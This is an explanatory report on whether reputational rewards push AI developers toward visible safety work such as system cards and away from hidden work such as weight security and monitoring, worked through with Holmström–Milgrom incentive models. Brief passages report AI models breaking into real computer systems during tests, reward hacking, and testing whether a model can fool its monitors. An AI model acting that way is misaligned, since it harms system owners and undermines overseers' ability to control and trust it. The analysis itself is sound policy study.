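# Multitask incentives and AI safety: does rewarding visible work starve the work outsiders cannot see?

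## What the claim says and which safety work outsiders can see

The multitask problem is a result in the economics of incentives. When other people can measure only some of a person's duties, a stronger reward for those duties can pull effort away from the rest. Economists developed this result with employees and their pay in mind, but it may also describe the companies that build advanced AI, whose reward for safety work is largely a good reputation.

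Suppose one of these developers has ten engineers free for a quarter. They could test the newest model for dangerous abilities and write a report that the company publishes for customers, journalists and officials. Or they could limit who inside the company can copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model without its safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described such limits in an older post on frontier model security. Nobody has standing access to the critical systems, and anyone who needs to get in must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. This work inconveniences colleagues, and if it succeeds, nothing happens, so hardly anyone outside the company would know whether it had been done.

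Companies do make choices like this one. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic said it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during a company-wide push. Because those engineers came from product work rather than evaluation reports, the episode is much better evidence of how much a company spends on protection in total than of how it divides its safety staff.

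### Principal, agent and reputation

Economists call the party who wants work done the principal and the party who does it the agent. The agent knows more about their own effort than the principal can observe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with schoolteachers. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills that the tests cover. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece may make more pieces of worse quality, or wear out the shared machines. Incentive pay has to motivate hard work and divide the risk between principal and agent. When a job has several tasks, it also affects how the agent divides attention among them, and under some conditions a fixed wage works better.

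In the AI case, the agent is the company. The principal is a loose group of customers, investors, job-seekers and regulators who want its models to be safe and have something to offer it. None of them writes the company a contract that covers its safety work as a whole, but they can give it a reputational reward: the extra business, better recruits, easier investment or lighter regulation that a company gains when outsiders think well of its safety. There is some reason to think companies want this reward. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, expect that openness may improve developers' practices partly because developers want to look "best in class".

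But outsiders can only reward what they know about. Here, safety work is visible if outsiders can judge that it exists and roughly how good it is, and hidden if they can't readily judge its amount or quality. Work can be hidden without being secret. If a company announces that it guards its model weights but outsiders can't tell how well it does so, that work is still hidden.

Work that outsiders cannot see may still be rewarded. In an early interview with VentureBeat, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, said he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the file that holds the weights, and that the company was putting more security resources there than anywhere else. A company has its own reasons to guard an asset that valuable, whether or not outsiders give it credit.

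Researchers also apply the same theorem to AI systems. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) treats a system trained on an incomplete reward as the agent. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) argues that any such system will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation misses. This report is about the companies, which can shift staff and money toward visible work regardless of what their models do.

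### Ten kinds of safety work

Outsiders may be able to see whether a company does a safety activity, how much of it the company does, or how well. Often they can see some of these but not others. The entries below are judgements about a typical large developer, and particular companies disclose more or less.

| Safety activity | Can outsiders see that it exists? | How much of it? | How well the company does it? |
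|---|---|---|---|
| System cards (documents published with a model, reporting its tests and safeguards) | Yes | Partly: they can count the tests that the company reports | Partly: the methods are often missing |
| Benchmark results (scores on standard test sets) | Yes | Only the runs that the company chose to report | Fairly well, if they can rerun the test on the released model |
| Safety frameworks (policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards) | Yes | Yes, as far as the text goes | They can judge the text, but seldom the compliance |
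| Published research | Yes | Yes, apart from what stays in the drawer | Mostly: other researchers can check it |
| Bug bounties (prizes for strangers who report flaws) | Yes, or nobody would enter | Partly: the rules and prizes, rarely the reports that come in | Partly: they can look for flaws that remain |
| Weight security | Sometimes, from the company's own account | Hardly | No, short of a known theft |
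| Insider-threat controls (against staff who might steal or sabotage) | Rarely | No | No |
| Monitoring of internally used models | Sometimes | Rarely | No, unless the company invites them in |
| Training-data checks (for poisoned or dangerous material) | Sometimes | Hardly | Only indirectly, through the finished model's behaviour |
| Decisions not to train a model | Only if the company announces them | No | No: there is nothing to inspect |

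A decision not to train a model is the extreme case of safety work that is hard for outsiders to see. Even when a company announces such a decision, outsiders have trouble telling whether it held back for safety reasons or lacked the chips.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough check on this sorting. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues think companies have a clear market incentive to do. On model weight security, the average score was 17%, eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic gave evidence of a programme against insider threats.

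A zero means that the scorers found no adequate public documentation; it doesn't prove that the company neglects security. The companies had promised to protect their weights but hadn't promised to publish how, and a full description might help a thief. Some of the 16 also build few models of their own, so the promise hardly applies to them. Because the scores measure visibility, they are good evidence for the table but poor evidence of how much hidden work goes on.

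The bug bounty result is harder to reconcile with the expectation that companies do whatever work is visible. A bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that runs one has good reason to advertise it. Yet eight of the 16 companies scored zero on the bug bounty promise, so evidently companies can neglect work even when it is easy to show.

Specialists outside the companies can see little more than the public can. RAND, a research institute, has studied in detail how to protect AI developers' secrets, but it wrote only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" its more basic security measures.

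Company disclosures give outsiders only limited help in judging safety work. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Opus 4, it described more than 100 controls for protecting the weights. These include requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because weights are very large files, the speed limit gives defenders time to notice a theft. Readers of the announcement still cannot tell whether the controls would stop a competent attacker.

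A public dispute that followed showed the limits of such an account. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued from public facts about cloud hosting that the company fell short of its own written standard. Clinton, by then writing as deputy security chief, replied that the protections cover cloud environments without exception, and that he could not discuss specific partnerships. The argument then moved to whom the word "insider" covers in the policy, and the two sides still disagreed. Any reader of the policy can take a view on that question of wording, but outsiders cannot check how well the defences would hold. Habryka granted that a company which offers more proof of its security may also be showing attackers where to attack.

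Outsiders can see even less of the models that a company uses internally. Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on them. They recommend that developers disclose information outsiders do not routinely learn, such as roughly how many employees have access, what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if the model can fool its monitors. Sometimes outsiders don't even know that the model exists. The public learned that Anthropic had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 only from the company's 186-page risk report, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered in August, so nobody outside could have asked before then how the company was monitoring it.

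Some outsiders can see more than others. California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from AI, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, so regulators get information that the public does not. Companies can also give outsiders access. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. During that time Rein could see how good the monitoring was, but almost nobody else outside the company could.

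### A visible document can have hidden quality

The work in the upper rows of the table is less transparent than it looks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that system cards often leave out the methods behind outside assessments and sometimes don't name the assessors. They add that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld its bad results.

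Suppose the company assigns all ten engineers to the evaluation report. They can add three more tests, which will lengthen the results table, or they can spend the same weeks checking whether an existing test draws out the worst the model can do, which may not change the published text at all. Readers will notice the extra tests, so the multitask problem also arises within work that counts as visible.

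The company may not know how good its own evaluation is, either. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present" (misalignment means behaviour at odds with what the developer intended). A reader of the resulting document had little chance of catching a problem that the auditors themselves had missed.

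A company can also publish a document about safety work that outsiders can't see. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, sets out public goals for security, alignment and other areas. Outsiders still can't inspect most of the work, but they can later check whether the company claims to have met its goals.

Brundage and colleagues also infer from this that careful developers bear the higher cost of real safety work, while less careful ones can make similar claims for less money. This is closely related to the multitask problem, but it concerns which companies prosper. The multitask problem arises when a single company, even one with no competitors, decides how its people should spend their time.

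### Three claims that people run together

Complaints about safety work at AI companies tend to mix three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. To separate them, suppose the public would be best served if a developer had twenty safety engineers, with eight working on evaluation reports and twelve on guarding the model weights.

One complaint is that there is too little safety work overall. The developer might have ten engineers on safety, four on reports and six on the weights, which is the right split but on half the budget there should be. Cost or haste could explain the shortfall, regardless of which work outsiders can see.

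Another complaint is that the mix of safety work is wrong. The developer has its ten engineers, but seven of them write reports and only three guard the weights. This could have many causes. Managers may have misjudged the danger of theft, or people who can run evaluations may be easier to hire than people who can secure a data centre.

The multitask claim, which is narrower than either, is that the reward for visible work made the mix worse. Under this claim, the developer would have split its engineers five and five without any credit from outsiders, and it moved two of them from the weights to the reports because reports earn credit. From here on, "tilt" means a shift toward visible work caused by the reward for it. A lopsided staff list can't establish a tilt. One would need to know what the same company would have done under a weaker reward, or compare companies whose rewards differ.

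A shift toward visible work also need not reduce the hidden work. Suppose a developer has five evaluators and five people guarding its model weights, and the credit from its reports lets it hire five more evaluators. The hidden share of the work falls from a half to a third, but five people still guard the weights. For the hidden work itself to shrink, the two tasks have to compete for something the company cannot easily buy more of, such as the time of its best engineers or the attention of its managers.

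The right advice depends on which complaint is correct. If companies do too little safety work overall, more public praise for those that publish good evaluations could well help, because it gives them a reason to spend more. But if companies favor visible safety work over work outsiders cannot see, the same praise could draw engineers away from securing model weights.

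## The Holmström–Milgrom model, worked through with numbers

Credit for evaluation reports may draw engineers away from securing model weights, depending on how the two jobs compete for their effort. We can calculate this effect with Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model. We begin with their agent, an employee who works for pay, because that case is simpler than a company that works for its reputation.

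Suppose a developer employs an engineer who has two tasks. She writes evaluation reports, which her manager can count, and she helps guard the model weights, work he can't assess at all. Her effort on reports is t₁ and her effort on security is t₂. The manager is the principal and the engineer is the agent.

Her effort has a private cost, C(t₁, t₂), which puts a money figure on tiredness, tedium and whatever else she would rather be doing. The manager sees only a noisy signal of the effort that goes into reports:

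x = t₁ + ε

Here ε is luck, such as a test that crashes through no fault of hers. It averages zero and has variance σ², which is larger when the signal is noisier. The manager pays her a fixed salary β plus α for each unit of the signal x, so her pay is αx + β. We call α the strength of the reward.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström explained a reason for paying the same amount for every unit. A salesperson who earns a bonus for hitting a monthly target may push sales into the next month once she has hit it or has no hope of doing so. If every sale earns the same, she has no such reason to wait. Holmström and Milgrom had shown in an earlier paper that a straight-line rule is best for an agent who has a particular attitude to risk and can watch her results and adjust her effort as she goes.

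The reward exposes the engineer to luck, which she dislikes. If r measures how much she dislikes it, the job is worth as much to her as a certain payment of

αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

The last term is the price of the risk. The variance of her pay is α²σ², so doubling the reward quadruples it. The manager doesn't mind risk, and he keeps the value of her work, B(t₁, t₂), minus what he pays her. Adding the two positions together makes the pay cancel, since it only moves money from one of them to the other. What remains is the surplus that they have to share:

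B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

The best α maximizes this surplus, given how the engineer will respond. The salary then determines how the surplus is divided.

### How the engineer divides her effort

The engineer adds effort to her reports until one more unit would cost her as much as it earns. If C₁ is the cost to her of one more unit of report work and C₂ is the cost of one more unit of security work, she chooses her efforts so that

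C₁ = α and C₂ = 0

She works on each task until its marginal cost equals its reward. Security earns her nothing extra, so she does it only until more would be a burden. Luck doesn't affect her choice, because she bears the same risk however hard she works.

To see what follows, take a specific cost:

C = ½(t₁ − 10)² + ½(t₂ − 10)² + γ(t₁ − 10)(t₂ − 10)

This cost is lowest, at zero, when she does 10 units of each task. If she did less, she would be bored or feel she was neglecting her job. The number γ, which lies between −1 and 1, sets how the tasks interact. If γ is positive, they are substitutes, so more work on reports makes each unit of security work harder for her, perhaps because both need her most alert hours. If γ is negative, they are complements. For instance, an isolated computer system she builds to run her evaluations might also make the weights easier to guard.

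Suppose a unit of report work is worth 4 to the manager and a unit of security work is worth 12, ignoring risk for now. On a flat salary the engineer does 10 units of each, so her work is worth 40 + 120 = 160.

Now the manager offers her 6 for every unit of report work. Suppose first that γ = 0.5. The condition C₂ = 0 becomes (t₂ − 10) + 0.5(t₁ − 10) = 0, so for each unit she adds to reports she takes half a unit off security. Putting this into C₁ = 6 gives 0.75(t₁ − 10) = 6, so she does 18 units of report work and 6 of security. Her total effort has risen from 20 to 24, but her work is worth 72 + 72 = 144, which is less than the manager got before he offered a reward.

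With γ = −0.5, the same steps give 18 units of report work and 14 of security work, worth 72 + 168 = 240. The effort costs her 24 in both cases.

Suppose her flat salary had been 100, which left the manager 60 of the 160. To keep her as well off as before, he must now pay her 108 for the reports and a fixed salary of 16, for a total of 124. If the tasks are substitutes he keeps 20, and if they are complements he keeps 116.

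In both cases, the manager sees report work rise from 10 to 18, and the engineer wants another 24 as compensation. He therefore cannot tell from these visible results whether the reward has helped or hurt him. To find out, he would have to learn something about the security work itself, or about how the two tasks interact for her.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) call the harmful case the "effort-substitution problem" in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*. Like Holmstrom and Milgrom, they link it to tasks that are substitutes for each other from the agent's perspective.

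### The best reward on the measured task

If the manager knew the engineer's costs, he could calculate what to offer. For an agent who does some of both tasks, when the principal can measure only task 1, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive this reward:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of report work and of security work, here 4 and 12. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which the marginal cost of each task rises as the engineer does more of it. C₁₂ is the amount that one more unit of either task adds to the marginal cost of the other. In the example, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1, and C₁₂ is γ.

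The top line is the value of a unit of report work after allowing for its effect on security. For each unit the engineer adds to reports, she has to change security by −C₁₂/C₂₂ units to keep C₂ at zero. If the tasks are substitutes, security falls and the manager loses B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂. Without risk, he should pay her the net value of the unit, because she will then weigh her own cost against everything her report work does for him. The net value is 4 − 6 = −2 when γ = 0.5 and 4 + 6 = +10 when γ = −0.5.

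The denominator accounts for risk. The expression C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ is the increase in reward needed to get one more unit of report work from her, which is 0.75 in both cases. The reward should be weaker when the signal is noisier, she dislikes risk more, or she responds less to money. If rσ² is 4, for example, the denominator is 4, and the best rewards shrink to −0.5 and +2.5. Noise can't change the sign of the best reward, because the sign depends only on the numerator.

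Without risk, the example works out as follows for four values of γ:

| How the tasks interact | Effort at a reward of 6 (reports, security) | Value of the work | Cost of the effort | Surplus (160 on flat pay) | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements, γ = −0.5 | 18, 14 | 240 | 24 | 216 | +10 |
| Independent, γ = 0 | 16, 10 | 184 | 18 | 166 | +4 |
| Weak substitutes, γ = 0.2 | 16.25, 8.75 | 170 | 18.75 | 151.25 | +1.6 |
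| Stronger substitutes, γ = 0.5 | 18, 6 | 144 | 24 | 120 | −2 |

In the row for weak substitutes, a reward of 6 lowers the surplus, but a reward of 1.6 leaves the manager and engineer better off than flat pay does, even though security work falls from 10 units to about 9.7. So a reward can be worth having even if it shifts effort toward the visible task. In this example, rewarding reports is a mistake at every strength only when γ is above one third, because each report then displaces security work worth more than the report.

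A best reward of −2 means that the manager should fine the engineer for writing reports. That may be hard to do, since she could put fewer reports on record without changing how she works. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if an agent can freely lower her measured performance, the principal's best option may be to offer no reward, even for a task that is useful in itself and that the principal can measure perfectly.

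Even if the fine worked, it would only raise the surplus from 160 to about 163. A manager who could measure and reward both tasks would have her do about 7 units of report work and 23 of security, for a surplus of about 235. In this example, getting the reward for visible work right captures less than 4% of what he could gain by being able to see the hidden work, and weakening that reward mostly prevents damage.

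Something outside the manager's control may also fix the reward for reports. If it has to stay at 6 and γ is 0.5, he would have to find some way to give the engineer 3 for each unit of security work just to keep her at 10 units. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the general point that when tasks are substitutes, an employer can encourage one either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it.

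In practice the manager may have some poor measure of the hidden task. Holmström's lecture gives the example of a firm that can count sales exactly but can gauge its reputation only from patchy customer feedback. The firm should pay the agent the full value of each sale if the two tasks don't compete for the agent's time, and a bit less if they do. At full payment, the last sale is worth only about as much as the effort the agent puts into it, so losing it does almost no harm, and the agent spends the time saved on reputation.

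The formula includes how the tasks interact in the agent's costs (C₁₂), but not how they interact in their value to the principal. People often confuse the two when they discuss complementary tasks. An evaluation may be worth much more when the model's weights are secure, because someone who stole them could remove the safeguards that the evaluation led to. Evaluation and security are then complements for the public, but if both draw on the same engineer's best hours, they are still substitutes for her, and rewarding one will pull her away from the other.

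### When any reward drives the other task to zero

So far, a reward of 6 has reduced security work from 10 units to 6. When γ is 0.5, eliminating security work takes a reward of 15, nearly four times what the reports are worth. A reward that "starves" hidden work has a more extreme effect, which appears in Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition.

If γ is exactly 1, the cost in the example becomes ½(t₁ + t₂ − 20)². The engineer's cost then depends only on her total hours, however she divides them between the two tasks. Economists call such tasks perfect substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this assumption for most of their paper.

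They add that the measured task is worth nothing without the unmeasured one, so B(t₁, 0) = 0 however large t₁ is. They also assume that the agent will do some total amount of work, t̄ (20 in the example), without a reward, because up to that point she would rather work than not. The proposition is that under these conditions the best straight-line pay rule is a fixed wage, with α = 0, even if the agent doesn't mind risk.

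The proof compares three kinds of pay. With a fixed wage, the engineer works t̄ hours and doesn't care how she splits them, so she has no reason to refuse the split the manager likes best. Both tasks get done, and nobody bears any risk.

Suppose he offers a positive reward for reports, however small. An hour on either task tires her equally, but only hours on reports are rewarded, so she spends all her time on reports. The value of her work falls to zero. She also works more than t̄ hours, which is costly, and she may bear some risk.

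If the reward is negative, she drops the reports and works at most t̄ hours on security. The manager could have asked for the same hours under a fixed wage without exposing her to risk, so he gains nothing from a negative reward. That leaves the fixed wage as the best choice.

Suppose the work is worth 16√(t₁t₂), which is zero if either task is left undone. On a flat salary the engineer does 10 units of each, worth 160, as before. If the manager offers a reward of 0.01, her total effort rises from 20 to 20.01, but all of it goes into reports, so her work is worth nothing. With γ = 0.5, the same reward would reduce security work by less than 0.01 units.

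Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the proposition to home remodelling. Delays are common and very disruptive, yet contracts with builders rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. In commercial construction, where the work is more standardised and buyers can check its quality, such bonuses are common. A homeowner can see whether the builder finished on time but can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail, so a bonus for speed might be a poor bargain. They acknowledge in a footnote that the theory isn't the only explanation, since homeowners often change the design partway through, which would nullify a clause about timing.

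The result depends on each of the assumptions. If the unmeasured task is useful but not essential, giving it up can be the right decision. Suppose effort is perfectly interchangeable, but reports are worth 12 a unit and security only 4. On flat pay, the manager does best by asking for 20 units of reports, worth 240. With a reward of 12 a unit, the engineer does 32 units, worth 384, at a cost to her of 72, so the surplus rises from 240 to 312. She does no security work in either case.

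The agent's willingness to do some work without a reward matters just as much. Economists had usually assumed that an agent does nothing unless someone pays her to, which is a harmless assumption with one task but not with two. If γ is again 0.5 but the engineer's cost is lowest when she does nothing, she does no security work on flat pay, so a reward for reports has none to displace. A reward of 4 gets 4 units of reports, worth 16, at a cost of 8, which is better than getting nothing.

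Many people probably do work partly for its own sake. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written to explain Holmström's Nobel prize, notes that a worker may prefer some effort to complete idleness. But one has to find out case by case whether an agent would do any of the hidden task without a reward. If engineers would never have worked on weight security without one, praise for evaluation reports cannot have stopped them.

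The assumption that effort is interchangeable is also somewhat suspect, because it presupposes that the tasks compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that this limits their model, since it makes all activities equal substitutes and rules out complements. Their more general formula doesn't have this restriction and, as the table shows, can give a strong reward for the visible task. So the familiar summary of their paper, that rewarding measurable work drives out unmeasurable work, describes a result for a particular kind of effort cost.

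Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, relax another part of the set-up by allowing tasks to be complements or substitutes, as they might be for a manager overseeing several projects. They identify excessive concentration of effort as another source of inefficiency, and find that the best pay schemes are generally "fragile", meaning that small changes in the setting matter a great deal.

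If the principal can measure both tasks and effort is interchangeable between them, he can keep the agent working on both by paying equally for each, since she then has no reason to favour either. But this works only if she finds the tasks equally hard. Ederer and colleagues study agents who each find one task easier, when the principal doesn't know which. They prove that if he announces his rates in advance and makes pay linear in measured performance, he can't get both types of agent to work on both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. So equal pay for evaluations and other work may not keep an engineer working on both if she privately prefers evaluations.

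All of this assumes that the agent gains nothing from the hidden task beyond the satisfaction of doing some of it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's second proposition, the hidden task is looking after an asset, such as a machine or a shop, which the worker may own. If the employer owns the asset, the worker gains nothing from looking after it, and when both output and care are important enough, the best contract again pays a fixed wage. If the worker owns it, she keeps the benefit of her care. She then needs a strong reward for output, or she may spend too much time on the asset.

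They point to fast-food chains in which the company owned some shops and franchisees owned others. Franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of their sales and kept the rest, while the managers of company-owned shops typically received no explicit reward for sales or profit. The pattern fits the proposition, although the people who buy a franchise may also differ from those who take a salaried job.

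Ownership also matters for model weights. Apart from any credit from outsiders, a developer has reason to guard its weights only against losses it would suffer itself. If a thief used the model to harm other people, those people would bear much of the damage.

### When the measure counts the wrong things

In the example so far, every report the manager counted was worth something to him, and the only problem was that the count left out security. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied a related problem in which the measure itself diverges from what the principal wants. He showed that contracts based on such a measure generally don't produce the best possible effort, even when the agent doesn't mind risk. How strong the reward should be, and how well it works, depend on how the measure relates to the principal's objective.

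In Baker's model, the agent allocates effort badly across circumstances. Suppose the engineer knows that a new model has worrying abilities, so a thorough test this week is worth far more than one in a quiet week. Her manager can't tell the weeks apart and counts all tests alike, so she has no reason to save her effort for the week that matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that this is mathematically the same as having several tasks that the principal can't distinguish.

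Holmström's lecture gives a simpler version with two activities that raise the measure equally, though only one is worth anything to the principal. Suppose the manager counts the tests in an evaluation report. The engineer can spend effort on tests that probe for dangerous abilities, worth 8 per unit of effort, or on padding, easy tests that lengthen the results table but are worth nothing. Each kind of effort costs her half the square of its amount, and the cost of one does not depend on how much she does of the other.

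If the manager pays 8 a unit, the full value of a real test, she does 8 units each of real tests and padding. Her work is worth 64 and costs her 64, so there is no surplus. If he pays only 4, she does 4 units of each, and her work is worth 32 and costs her 16. That leaves a surplus of 16, the most he can get by paying for the count. If he could tell the real tests from the padding, he could get a surplus of 32.

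This example has no noise, so the manager can predict the count exactly. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, treats distortion and risk as separate properties of a performance measure, both of which affect how useful it is. Employees often like measures they can control precisely, such as costs, but Holmström warns that such measures tend to be partial and may warrant only a weak reward.

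His example of outright manipulation is Wells Fargo, an American bank that strongly rewarded its branch managers for selling extra products to existing customers. As the bank tightened its sales goals, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts raised the managers' measured performance but brought the bank only about $2.6 million, and it later paid $185 million in penalties.

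Baker's distortion is different from the displacement of hidden work, though the two are easy to confuse and a company may well suffer from both. In the padding example, real testing and padding don't compete. A stronger reward makes the engineer do more of each, and the harm is the effort wasted on padding. If a developer's safety documents turned out to be full of easy tests, this would be good evidence that outsiders were rewarding a distorted measure, but it wouldn't show that anyone had stopped guarding the weights in order to write the tests.

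## When reputation replaces pay: predictions for AI developers and rival explanations

In the worked example, one manager set the pay for evaluation reports and could lower it if it did harm. An AI developer is rewarded instead by the good opinion of customers, investors, recruits, regulators and the press. Its effort consists of staff time, computing power and management attention.

Much of the algebra carries over, but a reputation differs from a wage in who sets it and in what it rewards.

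### Nobody sets the total reward

Suppose each of the five audiences values good evaluation reports a little, adding 1.2 to what the company gains per unit of report work. Their combined reward is 6, the same as the manager's reward in the worked example.

With weak substitutes (γ = 0.2), the surplus without any reward is 160. It would rise to 161.25 if one audience gave credit for reports, but would be 161 with two audiences, 159.25 with three and 151.25 with all five. Each audience's credit would do good on its own, but the combined credit of all five would do harm, and nobody chose that total.

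No single audience can do much about this. When the tasks are stronger substitutes (γ = 0.5), the full reward of 6 cuts security work from 10 units to 6. If one audience stopped caring about reports, security work would recover only to 6.8, and that audience would lose a useful way of choosing between companies. A customer who picks the supplier with the more thorough evaluations is trying to buy a safe product, and probably hasn't thought about how the supplier divides its engineers' time.

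Mani and Mukand (2007), in *Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, make a similar point about elections. Holmström and Milgrom's advice for an agent who neglects one task is to weaken the reward for its other tasks. Mani and Mukand argue that voters can't do this, because the winner of an election takes everything, which inevitably makes the reward for looking good strong. AI developers don't face a winner-take-all contest, since a company with a slightly worse reputation keeps most of its customers, but nobody is in a position to weaken their reward for looking good either.

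Having many principals can also weaken incentives. In *The Internal Organization of Government*, Tirole (1993) argues that government agencies should have weak formal incentives, partly because the citizens they serve want different things and change their minds. The same disagreement could shrink a reputational reward. The sum of 6 is based on all five audiences wanting more evaluation reports, and an investor who thinks testing delays products would reduce it. But Tirole also holds that officials care about re-election, promotion and later jobs at least as much as people in private firms, so their reputational incentives can be strong even when their formal ones are weak.

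### Reputation as a guess about ability

A manager who pays for reports wants the reports themselves, but outsiders read a developer's safety report mostly to learn what kind of company wrote it, because they have to decide whether to trust its next model. Economists call the resulting incentive a career concern, after employees who work hard now so that future employers will think they are capable.

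*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) generalises a model of this kind that Holmström proposed. In its simplest version, measured performance is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Nobody, including the agent, knows the agent's ability. The market estimates ability from measured performance, and the agent's later pay equals that estimate.

Let V be the variance of ability, which is larger when outsiders know less about the agent, and let N be the variance of luck. One more unit of measured performance then raises the estimate of ability by

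V / (V + N)

If V is 1 and N is ¼, the estimate rises by 0.8. If outsiders already know the agent well, so that V is only 1/16, the estimate rises by 0.2. A developer with a settled reputation should therefore gain less from another good report than a newcomer does.

In this model, outsiders know how much effort to expect from a company and allow for it when they judge its ability. A company that made less effort than they expected would look less able than it is, so it keeps up the effort. All the developers could work hard on their reports without any developer looking better.

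Giving outsiders more information doesn't always make the agent work harder. Dewatripont and colleagues give the example of a student near the pass mark, who can have a stronger reason to study if the exam reports only pass or fail than if it reports an exact grade. They also prove that publishing a new measure doesn't change the agent's incentive to work if the market can already learn as much about ability from the existing measures alone. A new security score would thus leave this incentive unchanged if outsiders could already learn everything it shows about the company from evaluation reports.

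The same economists studied government officials with several tasks in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1999). They find that having several missions weakens officials' incentives, and weakens them more when outsiders are unsure which missions the agency is pursuing. "Safety" at an AI company might well be a fuzzy mission in this sense, since it covers everything from offensive language to stolen model weights. But according to Mani and Mukand, that analysis deals mainly with officials' total effort and largely leaves aside how tasks differ in visibility.

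Mani and Mukand adapt the model to study those differences. Their agent is a government that wants to stay in power and provides two public goods. Voters judge its competence from the results, but one good can be harder to judge than the other, either because its results are hard to see or because so many other things affect them that voters can't tell what the government contributed. Weight security is hard to judge for both reasons. Outsiders don't see the controls, and a year without a known theft may only mean that nobody capable tried.

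If N₁ is the noise in the visible good and N₂ the noise in the other, voters give the visible good this weight when they estimate competence:

(1/N₁) / (1/V + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂)

The weight on the less visible good has 1/N₂ in the numerator instead. The government gains more from the good with more weight, so if the two goods compete for resources, it favours the more visible one.

Applying these weights to the developer shows how much visibility matters. Suppose V is 1, the noise in reports is ¼, and the company gains 9 for each unit outsiders add to their estimate of it. The tasks are the stronger substitutes from the worked example, where the company does 10 units of each if it gets no credit for either.

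| How well outsiders can judge security | Reward per unit (reports, security) | Effort (reports, security) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 7.2, 0 | 19.6, 5.2 |
| Poorly (noise of 1) | 6, 1.5 | 17, 8 |
| As well as they judge reports (noise of ¼) | 4, 4 | 12.7, 12.7 |

When outsiders can't judge security at all, the company gets no credit for it and more credit for reports, because outsiders have nothing else to judge the company by. Both effects weaken the company's incentive to work on security.

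The weight each task gets doesn't depend on how much outsiders value it. In Mani and Mukand's model, a government would provide more of the visible good than of the other even if voters got no benefit from the visible one, because they would still use it to judge competence. Everyone who follows AI could agree that guarding model weights matters more than another benchmark result and still draw a company toward the benchmark by using it to decide which companies are careful. The extreme version of this result requires a government that cares only about holding office, but Mani and Mukand say the general pattern holds if it also cares somewhat about the goods.

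The paper's main illustration is India, which has prevented famines since independence but has done badly on chronic malnutrition, which kills many more people and gets less news coverage. The contrast fits the model, but the paper doesn't test it statistically, and malnutrition may simply be harder to fix than famine.

In this model, more democracy makes governments work harder overall because voters can remove them, but it can also widen the gap between the two goods. A bigger stake in reputation can affect the developer in the same way. If that stake doubles from 9 to 18, then in the middle row of the table reports rise from 17 units to 24 and security falls from 8 to 6. With weak substitutes, however, the same doubling raises security slightly, from about 10.3 units to 10.6. In this example, a bigger stake reduces hidden work only if outsiders' weight on security, as a fraction of their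 weight on reports, is below γ. That fraction is a quarter here, which is below the γ of 0.5 in the middle row but above the γ of 0.2 for weak substitutes.

In an extension of the model, ability and effort multiply each other, so voters' expectations affect how much reason the government has to try. If voters expect little effort on a good that is hard to judge, they put good results down to luck, and the government has little reason to try, whereas it gets credit and has more reason to try if they expect a lot. When the less visible good starts out with no effort, more democracy at first widens the gap and later narrows it. If this applies to AI developers, security could suffer partly because outsiders assume that nobody does it well, and stronger public pressure could eventually help it.

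Reputation can also reward work that formal measures miss. In *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design*, Kaarbøe and Olsen (2004) consider a doctor whose hospital can pay for the number of patients treated but can't write a contract for the quality of treatment. Other doctors hear about quality through professional networks, so treating patients well improves the doctor's reputation.

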